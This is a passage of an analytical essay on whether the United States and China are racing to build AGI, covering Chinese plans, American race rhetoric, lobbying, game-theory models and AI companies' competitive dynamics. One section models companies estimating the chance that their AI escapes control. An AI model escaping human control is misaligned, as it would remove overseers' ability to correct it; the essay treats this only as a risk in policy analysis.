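Even so, some of the sums are large. Amadori and colleagues report an investment of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in AI and robotics, citing an announcement by the state-owned Bank of China. Because the total combines the two, it's unclear how much of the money, if any, is meant for AGI.

In China, companies have expressed the clearest ambitions to build AGI. Executives at DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they are pursuing it, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu has called it the company's primary objective. Transformer argues that these companies invest a fraction of what American companies do, comparing the roughly $2 billion Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. Using Zhipu makes the gap look larger, since Alibaba has announced an investment more than 25 times what Zhipu has raised. The general point still holds, because the leading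 American developers are together investing hundreds of billions of dollars.

DeepSeek's success doesn't seem to have persuaded the government to pursue AGI. After its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang, the government's next annual report offered AI+, which was already in the previous year's report, and "AI-enabled phones and computers". A sceptic makes this point in *An anon asks the question*, an April 2025 ChinaTalk debate about whether China was racing. The sceptic also quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who said that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". The other side dismisses this as diplomatic rhetoric, which is fair, because a government that was racing would also have reason to say it, just as the hawks in Baliga and Sjöström's model announce that they are doves. The annual report is harder to dismiss because Chinese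 officials have to act on it.

Chinese discussion of superintelligence has increased since late 2025. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to discuss it, as a contrast to their own view that China isn't visibly racing. They still held that view in 2026, and added that neither country had yet imposed the kind of secrecy and technology controls used in the nuclear arms race.

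Much of this evidence depends on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work. He co-wrote both the article in The Wire China and the paper behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues also rely on him, so these sources should not count as separate confirmations of his finding. But anyone can check the Chinese plans, and the German Marshall Fund came to a similar view of them while urging Western governments to treat the Five-Year Plan as a warning.

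### Unwilling or unable?

China has no visible AGI project, but the reason is harder to establish. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese developers to bet everything on scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Spreading AI through the economy suits a country with strong industry, plentiful data and many mid-level engineers. This explanation supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding, but it weakens the hope that China doesn't want to race, because if a shortage of chips is holding China back, getting more chips could change its behaviour.

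Another possibility is that China is pursuing AGI by a route that Americans don't recognise. Pooled computing power is a good sign of a race only if AGI comes from training ever larger models, as most people in Silicon Valley expect. Several prominent Chinese scientists expect a different route, including Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner. Both think that a true AGI would need a body to act in the physical world. A government that took their advice would fund robots and new model architectures, which would look like industrial policy to officials in Washington.

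CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* similarly warns that Chinese organisations may have other routes to AGI. It says AGI is a goal of the national government as well as the companies, and treats DeepSeek's rise as confirmation that the two countries are racing. DeepSeek's rise is poor evidence of a race, because it showed how much a Chinese company could do with limited computing power, and the government reacted by promoting applications.

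Beijing could also be hiding a project. It has warned AI leaders not to travel to the United States, partly because it fears someone would press them for confidential information, so it evidently thinks they know things worth protecting. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot give away models they could have kept secret. Companies could still hold back their best work, and CSET thinks the United States and its allies have no reliable system for tracking Chinese progress. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends building one that would estimate how much electricity Chinese data centres use, track chip smuggling and keep lists of the most important researchers.

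Finding no evidence of a secret Chinese AGI project is more reassuring if the search was likely to uncover one. Suppose an American official initially sees a 30% chance that such a project exists. If American intelligence would have had a 50% chance of discovering it by now, finding nothing should lower the official's estimate to about 18%. If the chance of discovery was only 10%, the estimate should fall only to about 28%.

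China's armed forces want AI. According to the defence publisher Janes, the Five-Year Plan prioritises the army's shift towards "intelligentised" warfare, emphasising AI, autonomous systems and networked information. An army can do much of this with AI far short of AGI, so these plans are better evidence of an ordinary arms race than of a race to superintelligence. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, claims that all the companies behind China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection to the military. It is hard for an outsider to be sure of this for every company. Even if true, the claim is not very reassuring, because the army can download the published models.

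### What China's aims would change

The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one between a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. He and Ó hÉigeartaigh may both be right, since China could be competing hard over AI without racing for AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh observes that people who regard superintelligence as a fantasy can still want their country to stay ahead in a "normal" technology, and that this can justify some of the same actions.

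China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. If Chinese leaders do see AI this way, they might not welcome a treaty. In the earlier model, a government that sees a modest prize and almost no danger is in a deadlock, meaning that it prefers a joint race to joint restraint. Such a government would probably reject a general slowdown, because it would lose economic growth and gain nothing it cared about. It would lose much less from a ban on superintelligence alone, since it didn't expect to build superintelligence anyway. But it would have little reason to accept intrusive inspections, and it might change its mind once superintelligence looked achievable.

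For Washington, the important question is what China would do if the United States stopped. China's present behaviour doesn't answer this, because a country that is content to follow may want to lead if the leader stops. A commentator in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China’s Fast Follower* reports a "quiet confidence" in China that it won't fall far behind in AGI or superintelligence, and says China has national plans for the necessary data centres and chips. This is one person's impression, but it fits a strategy of staying close behind and letting the Americans make the mistakes.

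How much American officials should care about China's aims depends on how dangerous they think the race is. In the earlier example, if the risk of catastrophe was 2%, the United States would race regardless of what China wanted. At an 11% risk, it would hold back only if it put the chance of China racing below about 10%. Public evidence could hardly persuade an official that the chance is so low, because even the official with fairly good intelligence still saw an 18% chance of a secret project, and China might also start a new one after the Americans stopped. At a 20% risk, the chance would only have to be below 56%, and the public evidence could reasonably persuade an official of that.

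### Is the United States racing?

The US government doesn't clearly meet the test for a race to AGI either. The full title of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes the words "Winning the Race", and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote its statement that winning is "imperative" for the United States and its allies. Yet the plan avoids explicit mentions of AGI, as Vandenbroeck notes on the website World News Research. Official wording alone would suggest that China is now slightly more interested in AGI than the United States is, which is a good reason to consider other evidence as well.

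American officials disagree about what they are trying to win. The Biden administration reportedly imposed controls on chip exports partly to reach AGI before China, and a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024. Under Trump, according to Transformer, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as harmful and mistaken. David Sacks defined winning as the world running on American technology rather than China's. In August, China Electronics News (2026) described the contest in much the same way, saying that countries used to compete on technical performance and now compete with whole industries. Sacks and the Chinese newspaper may well be describing the same race, in which the two countries compete for customers rather than AGI.

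The sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China is hard to reconcile with a belief in a decisive race. Someone who thought that the first superintelligence would dominate the world, and that it might arrive within a few years, would be unlikely to sell the main rival the chips to build it. In April 2025 the US government banned exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, but it later agreed to let the more powerful H200 go to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this and other loosening of the controls as a sign that the government has not consistently tried to race.

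Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. That could make sense in a race for customers or a decades-long race to AGI, because it might keep China dependent for longer, but it makes little sense in a short race for a decisive advantage. The sales show that belief in such a short race doesn't control policy, although some people in Washington did hold that belief, and Krishnan and Sacks had to compete with them for influence.

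American companies meet more of the test's criteria. Their leaders say they are building AGI, and the companies spend accordingly. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that the race to AGI is real but is among American companies.

### How it looks from Beijing

Triolo is sure Chinese officials know about the American idea that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, but doubts they have thought through what it implies. Some people working on AI safety in China already see this American idea as a problem. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its Action Plan, whose first line announces "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

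Beijing's travel warnings suggest that it also fears more direct American pressure. Besides the loss of secrets, it reportedly feared that the United States might detain Chinese AI leaders as bargaining chips. In public, Chinese leaders have been more conciliatory. At the same conference in Shanghai, Li Qiang presented a plan for governing AI that called for "global solidarity" and common technical standards.

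One remark at a conference, one foreign analyst's judgement and a few official acts are weak evidence of what a government believes. If they are representative, though, the two countries' mistakes about each other are different, unlike those in Plous's account of the Cold War. Americans who think that the Chinese government is racing to AGI are going well beyond the public evidence, whereas the Action Plan supports Chinese officials who think that the United States wants to dominate AI. Those officials could go wrong by reading it as a plan to reach superintelligence first, because the government that published it was divided over whether even AGI was coming soon.

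Triolo thinks such a mistake could be dangerous well before anyone built a superintelligence. American companies depend on advanced chips from Taiwan. He warns that if Beijing came to believe those companies were close to AGI, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise have considered.

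## Who says there is a race, and does saying so create one?

Beijing's view of how close American companies are to AGI depends partly on what Americans say, so it matters who has been describing AI as a race and what they hoped to gain. *When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the American story of the race and argues that technology companies used it to win policies they wanted. The journalist Yi-Ling Liu, who co-wrote the paper, also told much of this story in Transformer. Liu's article discloses that Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the institutions that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China.

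### The story since 2017

American companies and analysts soon reacted to China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as important as the space race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restrictions on technology such as facial recognition could let Chinese companies get ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts that, according to his notes for the hearing, he also planned to answer any call to break up Facebook by saying that this would strengthen Chinese companies.

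AGI entered the discussion later. Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review that in 2021 and 2022 a general worry about the misuse of advanced AI became a worry about what China might do if it reached AGI first. The Biden administration restricted chip exports in October 2022. After ChatGPT came out the next month, some officials came to believe that AGI was close and that the first country to build it would dominate permanently.

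By 2025, people were using the race to argue for a wide range of policies.

| Speaker | Claim | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| **National Security Commission on AI** | China's progress "should concern all Americans" | Five times the Pentagon's AI spending, tighter controls on chip-making equipment |
| **Alexandr Wang, Scale AI** | China spends three times as much on AI | More military use of AI, which Scale sells |
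| **Dario Amodei, Anthropic** | China could overtake the US "economically and militarily" | Tighter chip controls |
| **Nvidia** | America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world" | Freedom to sell chips abroad |
| **OpenAI** | China's ruling party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Faster building of data centres, looser copyright rules |

Anthropic and Nvidia want opposite policies on chips, and each presents its own as the way to beat China. So a government can't decide which of them is right by appealing to the race. Invoking the race does seem to help people get heard, though. Samm Sacks of New America told Liu that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

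Some companies that warned about China won large contracts in this period. Scale won a $249 million contract from the Department of Defense in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The warnings may not have led to these contracts, since the armed forces had other reasons to buy AI.

### Sincere warnings and sales pitches

The clearest case of exaggeration, and one of the earliest, is Sam Altman's warning about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, began warning American intelligence officials about it in 2017, and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. When officials asked for a source, he answered "I've heard things", according to Futurism. An official who looked into the claim concluded it was just a sales pitch. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026)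 adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project.

All these accounts come from one investigation, which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in The New Yorker in April 2026, so they don't confirm each other. Farrow and Marantz also report that OpenAI's leaders once considered starting a bidding war among world powers, including China and Russia. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, said the aim was to "set up, basically, a prisoner's dilemma", in which any country that refused to fund OpenAI would be taking a risk. OpenAI dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting. If this is accurate, some of the people who later described the race as a fact had considered creating one to raise money.

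Other promoters of the story probably believed it. Jason Matheny, one of the people behind the chip controls, had studied existential risk at Oxford and had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation they had with senior Biden officials came back to China. Alvin Graylin, who doubts much of the story, grants in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Washington's strategy reflects "genuine strategic concerns".

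Belief and self-interest are also hard to separate in a single person. After warning in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake, Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. Investing this way suggests that he meant what he wrote, but it also gives him a financial reason not to change his mind.

### China as an argument against regulation

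In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* points out that within fifteen months Altman went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against a safety provision.

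Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main objection was that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. The campaign used the race as an argument, but it's unclear whether this affected the outcome.

In the second case, on 21 May 2026, Trump himself gave China as the reason for calling off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026), and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. The order would have set up a voluntary system for companies to give national security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release.

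Sources also gave other explanations. One told Axios, in *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), that Trump "just hates regulation". Some of the people who spoke to Nextgov said that several chief executives couldn't come to the ceremony. Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks had all talked to Trump shortly before, and Semafor's sources say they persuaded the White House to drop the order. PYMNTS notes that Musk has publicly disputed this.

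Sacks believes that regulation would make the United States fall behind China. But according to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, the worries he took to Trump were that voluntary testing would turn into a licensing regime and slow releases, and that a later president could make it compulsory. A company with no foreign rivals would have the same worries.

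The race was also a weak objection to this particular order. Waiting 90 days to release a model doesn't stop a company from using it internally to build the next one. Within two weeks Trump had signed a different version, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days (Cameron 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The argument about China may have helped to delay and weaken the order, but it didn't prevent it.

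By September, some of the people who had helped spread the story of an AI race wanted to slow down. In 2023 Amodei had told Congress that a pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". Now he said that Anthropic and its rivals must slow down, and Altman and Musk agreed. Two days later Trump replied that "whoever wins with AI wins", and complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Trump and his allies dismissed the calls as overblown or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Later that month, however, he announced an accord with AI companies that includes internal and external reviews (Scripps News, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), so he seems to accept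 some precautions if they are not called a slowdown.

### Groups that gain from an inflated threat

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder tried to explain why great powers so often expand until it ruins them. A few groups, such as a navy or an arms industry, benefit from an aggressive policy, while everybody shares the burden. No group is usually strong enough to get its way alone, so they back each other's projects, and the state takes on all of them at once. In Germany before 1914, heavy industry got a fleet, which alarmed Britain, and landowners got grain tariffs, which angered Russia. To win public support, the groups exaggerated foreign threats, and people tended to believe them because they had most of the expertise.

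Parts of this fit AI well. The companies that warn about China also know the most about AI, and few voters can check what they say. But they don't form a single coalition. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the order that Sacks lobbied against, and Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about chips. The companies have mostly argued over how to win the race, not whether there is one, even though rivals might be expected to expose each other's exaggerations. Perhaps each of them finds the idea of a race useful.

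Snyder thought democracies were better protected, since the voters who bear the burden of a policy can object to it. Some evidence supports this. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, found in May 2026 that 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. Such pressure may be partly why Trump signed an order after all.

Exaggeration can also trap the people who started it. Snyder called this blowback. Leaders come to believe their own propaganda, or find they can't drop it because the public and younger officials believe it. The exchange of September 2026 looks like an example, because the companies asked for a slowdown and the president answered with the argument they had used for years. But Trump might well have said the same without them, since he has for decades talked about trade with China as something to win or lose.

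### How a public message can start a race

Baliga and Sjöström showed in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012) that someone who wants a conflict can cause one without misleading anybody, whereas Snyder's groups get their way by misleading people. The paper uses much the same game as their earlier work on arms races, in which each side knows only its own cost of building weapons, but adds a hawkish propagandist in one country. The propagandist wants that country to build and the rival to hold back, knows how the home government is inclined, and can make a public statement before the two sides choose whether to build.

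A provocative statement makes the rival more likely to build, which the propagandist doesn't want, so it is worth making only if it changes whether the home government builds. A rival that hears one can therefore infer that the home government is undecided and that the statement is about to persuade it to build. The rival then builds, which gives the home government a good reason to build too.

Suppose that being the only one without weapons costs a side 6, that building alone brings a small advantage of 0.5, and that each side's cost of building is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. (Some types have a cost above 6 and never build, so fear can't spread to everyone as it did in the earlier example.) With no propagandist, building pays for any type whose cost is below

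0.5(1 − p) + 6p

where p is the chance that the other side builds. Since p is also the share of types below that cutoff, the cutoff is 1.6 and p is 20%.

If the propagandist issues a provocation, the home government is sure to build, so the rival builds whenever its own cost is below 6, which is 75% of the time. Given that chance, the home government builds at any cost below about 4.6. If the propagandist says nothing, the rival builds 35% of the time, and the home government builds only at a cost below about 2.4. The propagandist therefore speaks when the home government's cost is between about 2.4 and 4.6.

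| | No propagandist | Propagandist silent | Propagandist speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance that the rival builds** | 20% | 35% | 75% |

The chance that both sides build rises from 4% without a propagandist to about 31% with one. Even the propagandist's silence does damage, because the rival learns from it that the home government isn't one of the waverers. Those waverers would have held back without the propagandist, so ruling them out means committed builders make up more of the remaining cases.

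To play this role in an AI race, someone would have to know better than Beijing does how Washington is leaning, and would have to want the race for its own sake. A person who can telephone the president on the morning of a signing probably meets the first condition. It is less clear that such a person meets the second, since Sacks, for one, sees himself as responding to China.

The result also requires that players become more willing to race when they expect the other side to race, as in a stag hunt. Baliga and Sjöström found that in a game of chicken, where a side backs down if it expects the other to race, a hawkish propagandist has no effect, but a dovish one can change the outcome by making the home government milder and the rival bolder. People who say that American calls for a slowdown will only encourage China are assuming something like a game of chicken.

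### Can a prophecy of a race fulfil itself?

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton described how a false belief can cause the behaviour that makes it true. His main example is a sound bank that fails because a rumour that it is about to fail makes everyone withdraw their money. He thought wars could start the same way, if two countries were convinced that war was coming and each answered the other's defensive measures with its own. In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh raised a related worry about AI, and assessed the risks of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race.

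American talk of a race can create one only if China would otherwise hold back. If China had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, it would race whatever Americans said. Chinese leaders must also respond to the talk as a sign of what the United States will do, and Americans must then treat that response as proof that they were right.

The US government and AI companies both say there is a race. Trump's Action Plan opens with the race for "global dominance", and the companies had said similar things for years before it.

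There is also evidence that Chinese officials see American policy as hostile. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of pursuing "technological hegemony" and of obstructing other countries' technology. But he was complaining about what the United States had done, and he could have given much the same speech if Washington had imposed the same chip controls without mentioning a race. Talk of a race probably matters most through the policies it helps to justify.

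China's response is harder to attribute to the United States, because China set targets for making its own chips in 2015, well before the US chip controls and the talk of an AI race. American pressure seems to have strengthened this existing aim. After the Chinese government summoned Nvidia in 2025 over a suspected weakness in its chips, the University of Technology Sydney (2025) predicted a harder push for self-sufficiency, from software to chips. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the controls are at least as likely to have stimulated Chinese innovation as to have held it back. After nine years of talk about a race, China still has no visible state project to reach AGI first, the one response that would fulfil the prophecy.

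Merton wrote that after a self-fulfilling prophecy, "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof" that he was right all along. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sacks said that it showed how competitive the race was, and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order on AI. R1 showed that a Chinese company was close behind, but not that China would have kept going if the United States had slowed down.

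Smuggling is a clearer case, since it exists only because the United States restricts chip sales. Rosen (2026), in *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, describes attending a congressional hearing where the chairman, John Moolenaar, called China's smuggling of AI chips "a pervasive threat". The smuggling shows that Chinese companies badly want American chips, but they would want them for ordinary business even if there were no race.

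So there is a feedback loop between the two sides, but so far it has produced a contest over chips rather than a race to AGI. How far it goes depends on how strongly each side reacts. If each reaction is half as large as the one before, the total levels off at twice the first move, but if each is as large as the one before, the total keeps growing. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* forecasts a "snowball effect", in which harsher American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait, but nobody has measured how strongly either side reacts.

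### What experiments show about framing

Laboratory experiments support one part of the mechanism. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had people play a prisoner's dilemma called either the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game". The payoffs were identical, but players cooperated roughly twice as often in the Community Game.

The name could have changed what the players wanted or what they expected of each other. *Social Framing Effects* (Ellingsen and colleagues, 2012) tested this with a "Community Game" and a "Stock Market Game". The name made a difference when both players chose at once, but not when one chose after seeing the other's move. This suggests that the name mostly affects expectations, since a player who has seen the other's choice doesn't need to guess it. Calling AI a race could work in the same way, by making each government expect the worst of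 the other, although governments have far more than a name on which to base their expectations.

An experiment on AI itself found a smaller effect. In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) gave some Americans an article urging the United States to stay ahead of China, and others an article about the danger of war or about common humanity. They asked everyone whether the country should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. The articles barely changed the answers. Many people saw no conflict between the two policies and supported both.

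However, everyone in the experiment, including the comparison group, first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so the results can't show how the idea of a race affects people who haven't heard of it. They do suggest that one more article makes little difference to people who have. The participants were also ordinary Americans, whereas the mechanism depends on what officials in Washington and Beijing think.

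### Mutually assured deregulation

Abiri argues that the race story does harm by weakening regulation. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win, and he thinks this belief rests on three false assumptions: that a lead in AI lasts, that rules slow developers down a great deal, and that a country is safer if it gives up rules to get ahead. When each country acts on this belief, all of them lose the protection the rules gave them, a result he calls mutually assured deregulation.

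Abiri's claims imply that a government could leave the race to deregulate without a treaty, although the name suggests a trap that no country can escape alone. If a lead is soon lost, good rules barely slow development, and deregulation makes a country less safe, then each country does better to keep its rules even if its rival scraps them. In the terms of the four games, this is harmony, and a joint race to deregulate wouldn't be an equilibrium. Abiri attributes the race's persistence, much as Snyder would, to companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

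His evidence is uneven. He shows that leads in AI are short, though he relies on percentage gaps in test scores, which exaggerate how far China has caught up. Much of the research he cites on whether rules help or hinder innovation concerns environmental law, and AI may be different. If safety rules delay a developer by even a few months, a government that believes AI can give it a decisive advantage will still see a dilemma.

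Abiri also finds a milder version of the same thinking in Beijing. President Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. In 2023 China dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules for generative AI, along with an accuracy requirement that companies could hardly have met, but it kept its security assessments and strict content rules. China also had an economic reason to regulate its companies lightly, so this is weak evidence that the race made it deregulate.

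### The case for talking about a race

China published its plan to lead the world in AI in 2017, and American alarm was a response to it. Defenders of race language can fairly cite this against the view that Silicon Valley invented the competition. But the plan doesn't support the claims about AGI, because it described building an industry, with no finish line, and Altman's "AGI Manhattan Project" went well beyond it.

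Defenders can also say that a warning may be true even if it benefits the person who gives it, as when a smoke alarm company warns about fires. But if someone would give the same warning whether or not it was true, we learn very little from hearing it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that China has a secret AGI project, and a company that wants a government contract warns of one. If the official believes that the company would give this warning 90% of the time if the project existed and 80% of the time if it didn't, the warning should raise the official's estimate only to about 33%. The same warning should raise it to 79% if it came from someone for whom the second figure was 10%. The company's motive is a reason to look at plans, spending and chips instead of relying on the warning, but it isn't evidence that China isn't racing.

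The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, makes an argument that depends less on what China is trying to build. It says the United States would more or less obey an agreement to slow down, while Chinese officials would make sure China didn't. It compares this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and with Soviet behaviour under nuclear arms control. China is behind in models and chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. The fear of cheating is reasonable, since the Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme after signing a treaty that banned such weapons. But the argument is about what China would do under a treaty, and a government can prepare for cheating without announcing that it is in a race for dominance.

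A last defence of the warnings is that they worked. They helped bring about the chip controls, and a shortage of chips may be one reason China has no visible AGI project. In the Hudson Institute's defence of the controls, David Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He adds that leaders of Chinese AI companies describe limited access to chips as their main constraint. Merton called a prediction that fails because people act on it a suicidal prophecy. If that happened here, the people who warned of a Chinese race to AGI helped prevent it. But the absence of a race does not show that the warnings worked, because Washington would see the same thing if China had never wanted to race.

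## Do AI companies face the dilemma they describe?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke concluded that the real race to AGI is among American companies. The leaders of those companies often say they would like to go more slowly but a competitor would overtake them if they did. By September 2026 OpenAI was openly asking for help in slowing down, as Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

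A company's position differs from a country's because it can go bankrupt, its customers can quickly switch to a rival, and its researchers can take their ideas to a competitor. The law also restricts what companies may agree to with their rivals, which can make joint restraint hard to arrange even if they all want it.

### What the leaders believe about each other

When Sam Altman proposed what became OpenAI to Elon Musk in May 2015, he wrote that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. In 2017 two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They added that the control Musk wanted over OpenAI could make him a dictator instead.

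Amodei and other OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023. The founders of all three companies thought they would be better guardians of the technology than whoever was ahead at the time, and each new company added a competitor to the race.

Executives at the largest companies talk more about money. In July 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". Mark Zuckerberg said in 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being too slow was the bigger risk. That view is more plausible for Google and Meta, whose advertising profits can absorb the losses from over-investing. A younger company may not survive if it buys chips for growth that comes a year late. *We are near the end of the exponential*, a Dwarkesh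 Podcast interview with Amodei, discusses whether Anthropic buys too little computing power given how soon he expects powerful AI.

Some safety policies also let companies change their requirements if a rival moves first. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar provision in a footnote, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to a danger that someone else had already created.

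That is an argument for joining a race rather than holding back alone, and it works only if a second racer adds little danger. Such clauses could also set off a chain in which one company loosens its rules, a second cites the first to loosen its own, and a third cites the second, even though only the first wanted looser rules.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. This promise could end a race, but only if OpenAI regarded the rival as value-aligned, and its founders' emails suggest that would be hard.

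### When each company thinks it is the safest

Amodei builds AI because he thinks Anthropic can make it less dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the chance of disaster is not fixed like a roll of the dice, because developers can lower it by being careful. If so, it matters who wins, and a company that thinks it is unusually careful has an extra reason to race.

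This belief can make a stag hunt look like a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies value the outcomes as the two countries did earlier (W = 1, L = −1, D = −9). Each thinks its own AI would have a 5% chance of escaping control and its rival's a 20% chance, but the chance is actually 20% for both.

| Payoff | What each company believes | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| **T** (racing alone) | 0.50 | −1.00 |
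| **R** (joint restraint) | 0 | 0 |
| **P** (joint race) | −1.05 | −1.80 |
| **S** (restraint alone) | −2.60 | −2.60 |

Each company believes that racing alone is better than joint restraint, and each is wrong. An outsider can tell that at least one of them has made a mistake without knowing anything about AI, since they can't both be safer than the other. (If the actual chance were 5% for both, they would still have misjudged each other, but the game really would be a prisoner's dilemma.)

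### Does being first last?

In 2023 Anthropic told potential investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Amadori and colleagues quote this as an example of the belief that a small lead can become permanent. Several companies now have such models, and Amodei now writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Companies outside the leading group may still prove unable to catch up, but no company within the group has pulled away.

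The top of the AI model rankings changes quickly. On 17 November 2025 xAI's Grok 4.1 took first place on LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro displaced it the next day. About two weeks later Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI to improve ChatGPT.

Customers also move between AI companies. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of what businesses spend on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Menlo has an interest in that result, but other firms also found OpenAI losing share among businesses. According to the Chinese business commentator 杜 (2026), in *AI巨头放缓先进模型开发“虚与实”*, Anthropic's growth then slowed from 56% in May 2026, when its annualised revenue reached $47 billion, to below 20% by July, partly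 because of lower prices.

A company with a very good model can't charge a high price for long. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% in June 2025, less than two months after releasing it. That November, Anthropic priced Claude Opus 4.5 at a third of what it had charged for the previous Opus model.

The advantage of being first has lasted longer with the public. ChatGPT was still the most popular chatbot three years after its launch, even in months when other companies had better models. But this advantage came from launching a popular product early, and a company could keep it while slowing down its most dangerous research.

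All this evidence comes from a period when people did most of the research. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Amadori and colleagues describe the resulting fear that any gap will keep growing once AI does the research.

The gap in ability would grow, but the gap in time might not. Suppose a company's speed of progress depends only on how good its AI already is. A follower that is three months behind will then pass every milestone three months after the leader, however fast both are going. But as progress speeds up, the leader makes more progress in those three months. If AI doubles in ability every four months, the leader is about 1.7 times as good as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as good.

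Faster progress alone doesn't make a lead permanent. The leader would also have to use its lead to do something the follower couldn't undo, such as buying up the supply of chips or disabling the follower's systems. A company can legally buy up chips only up to a point, and to disable a rival's systems it would need a government's help or have to break the law.

### What restraint costs

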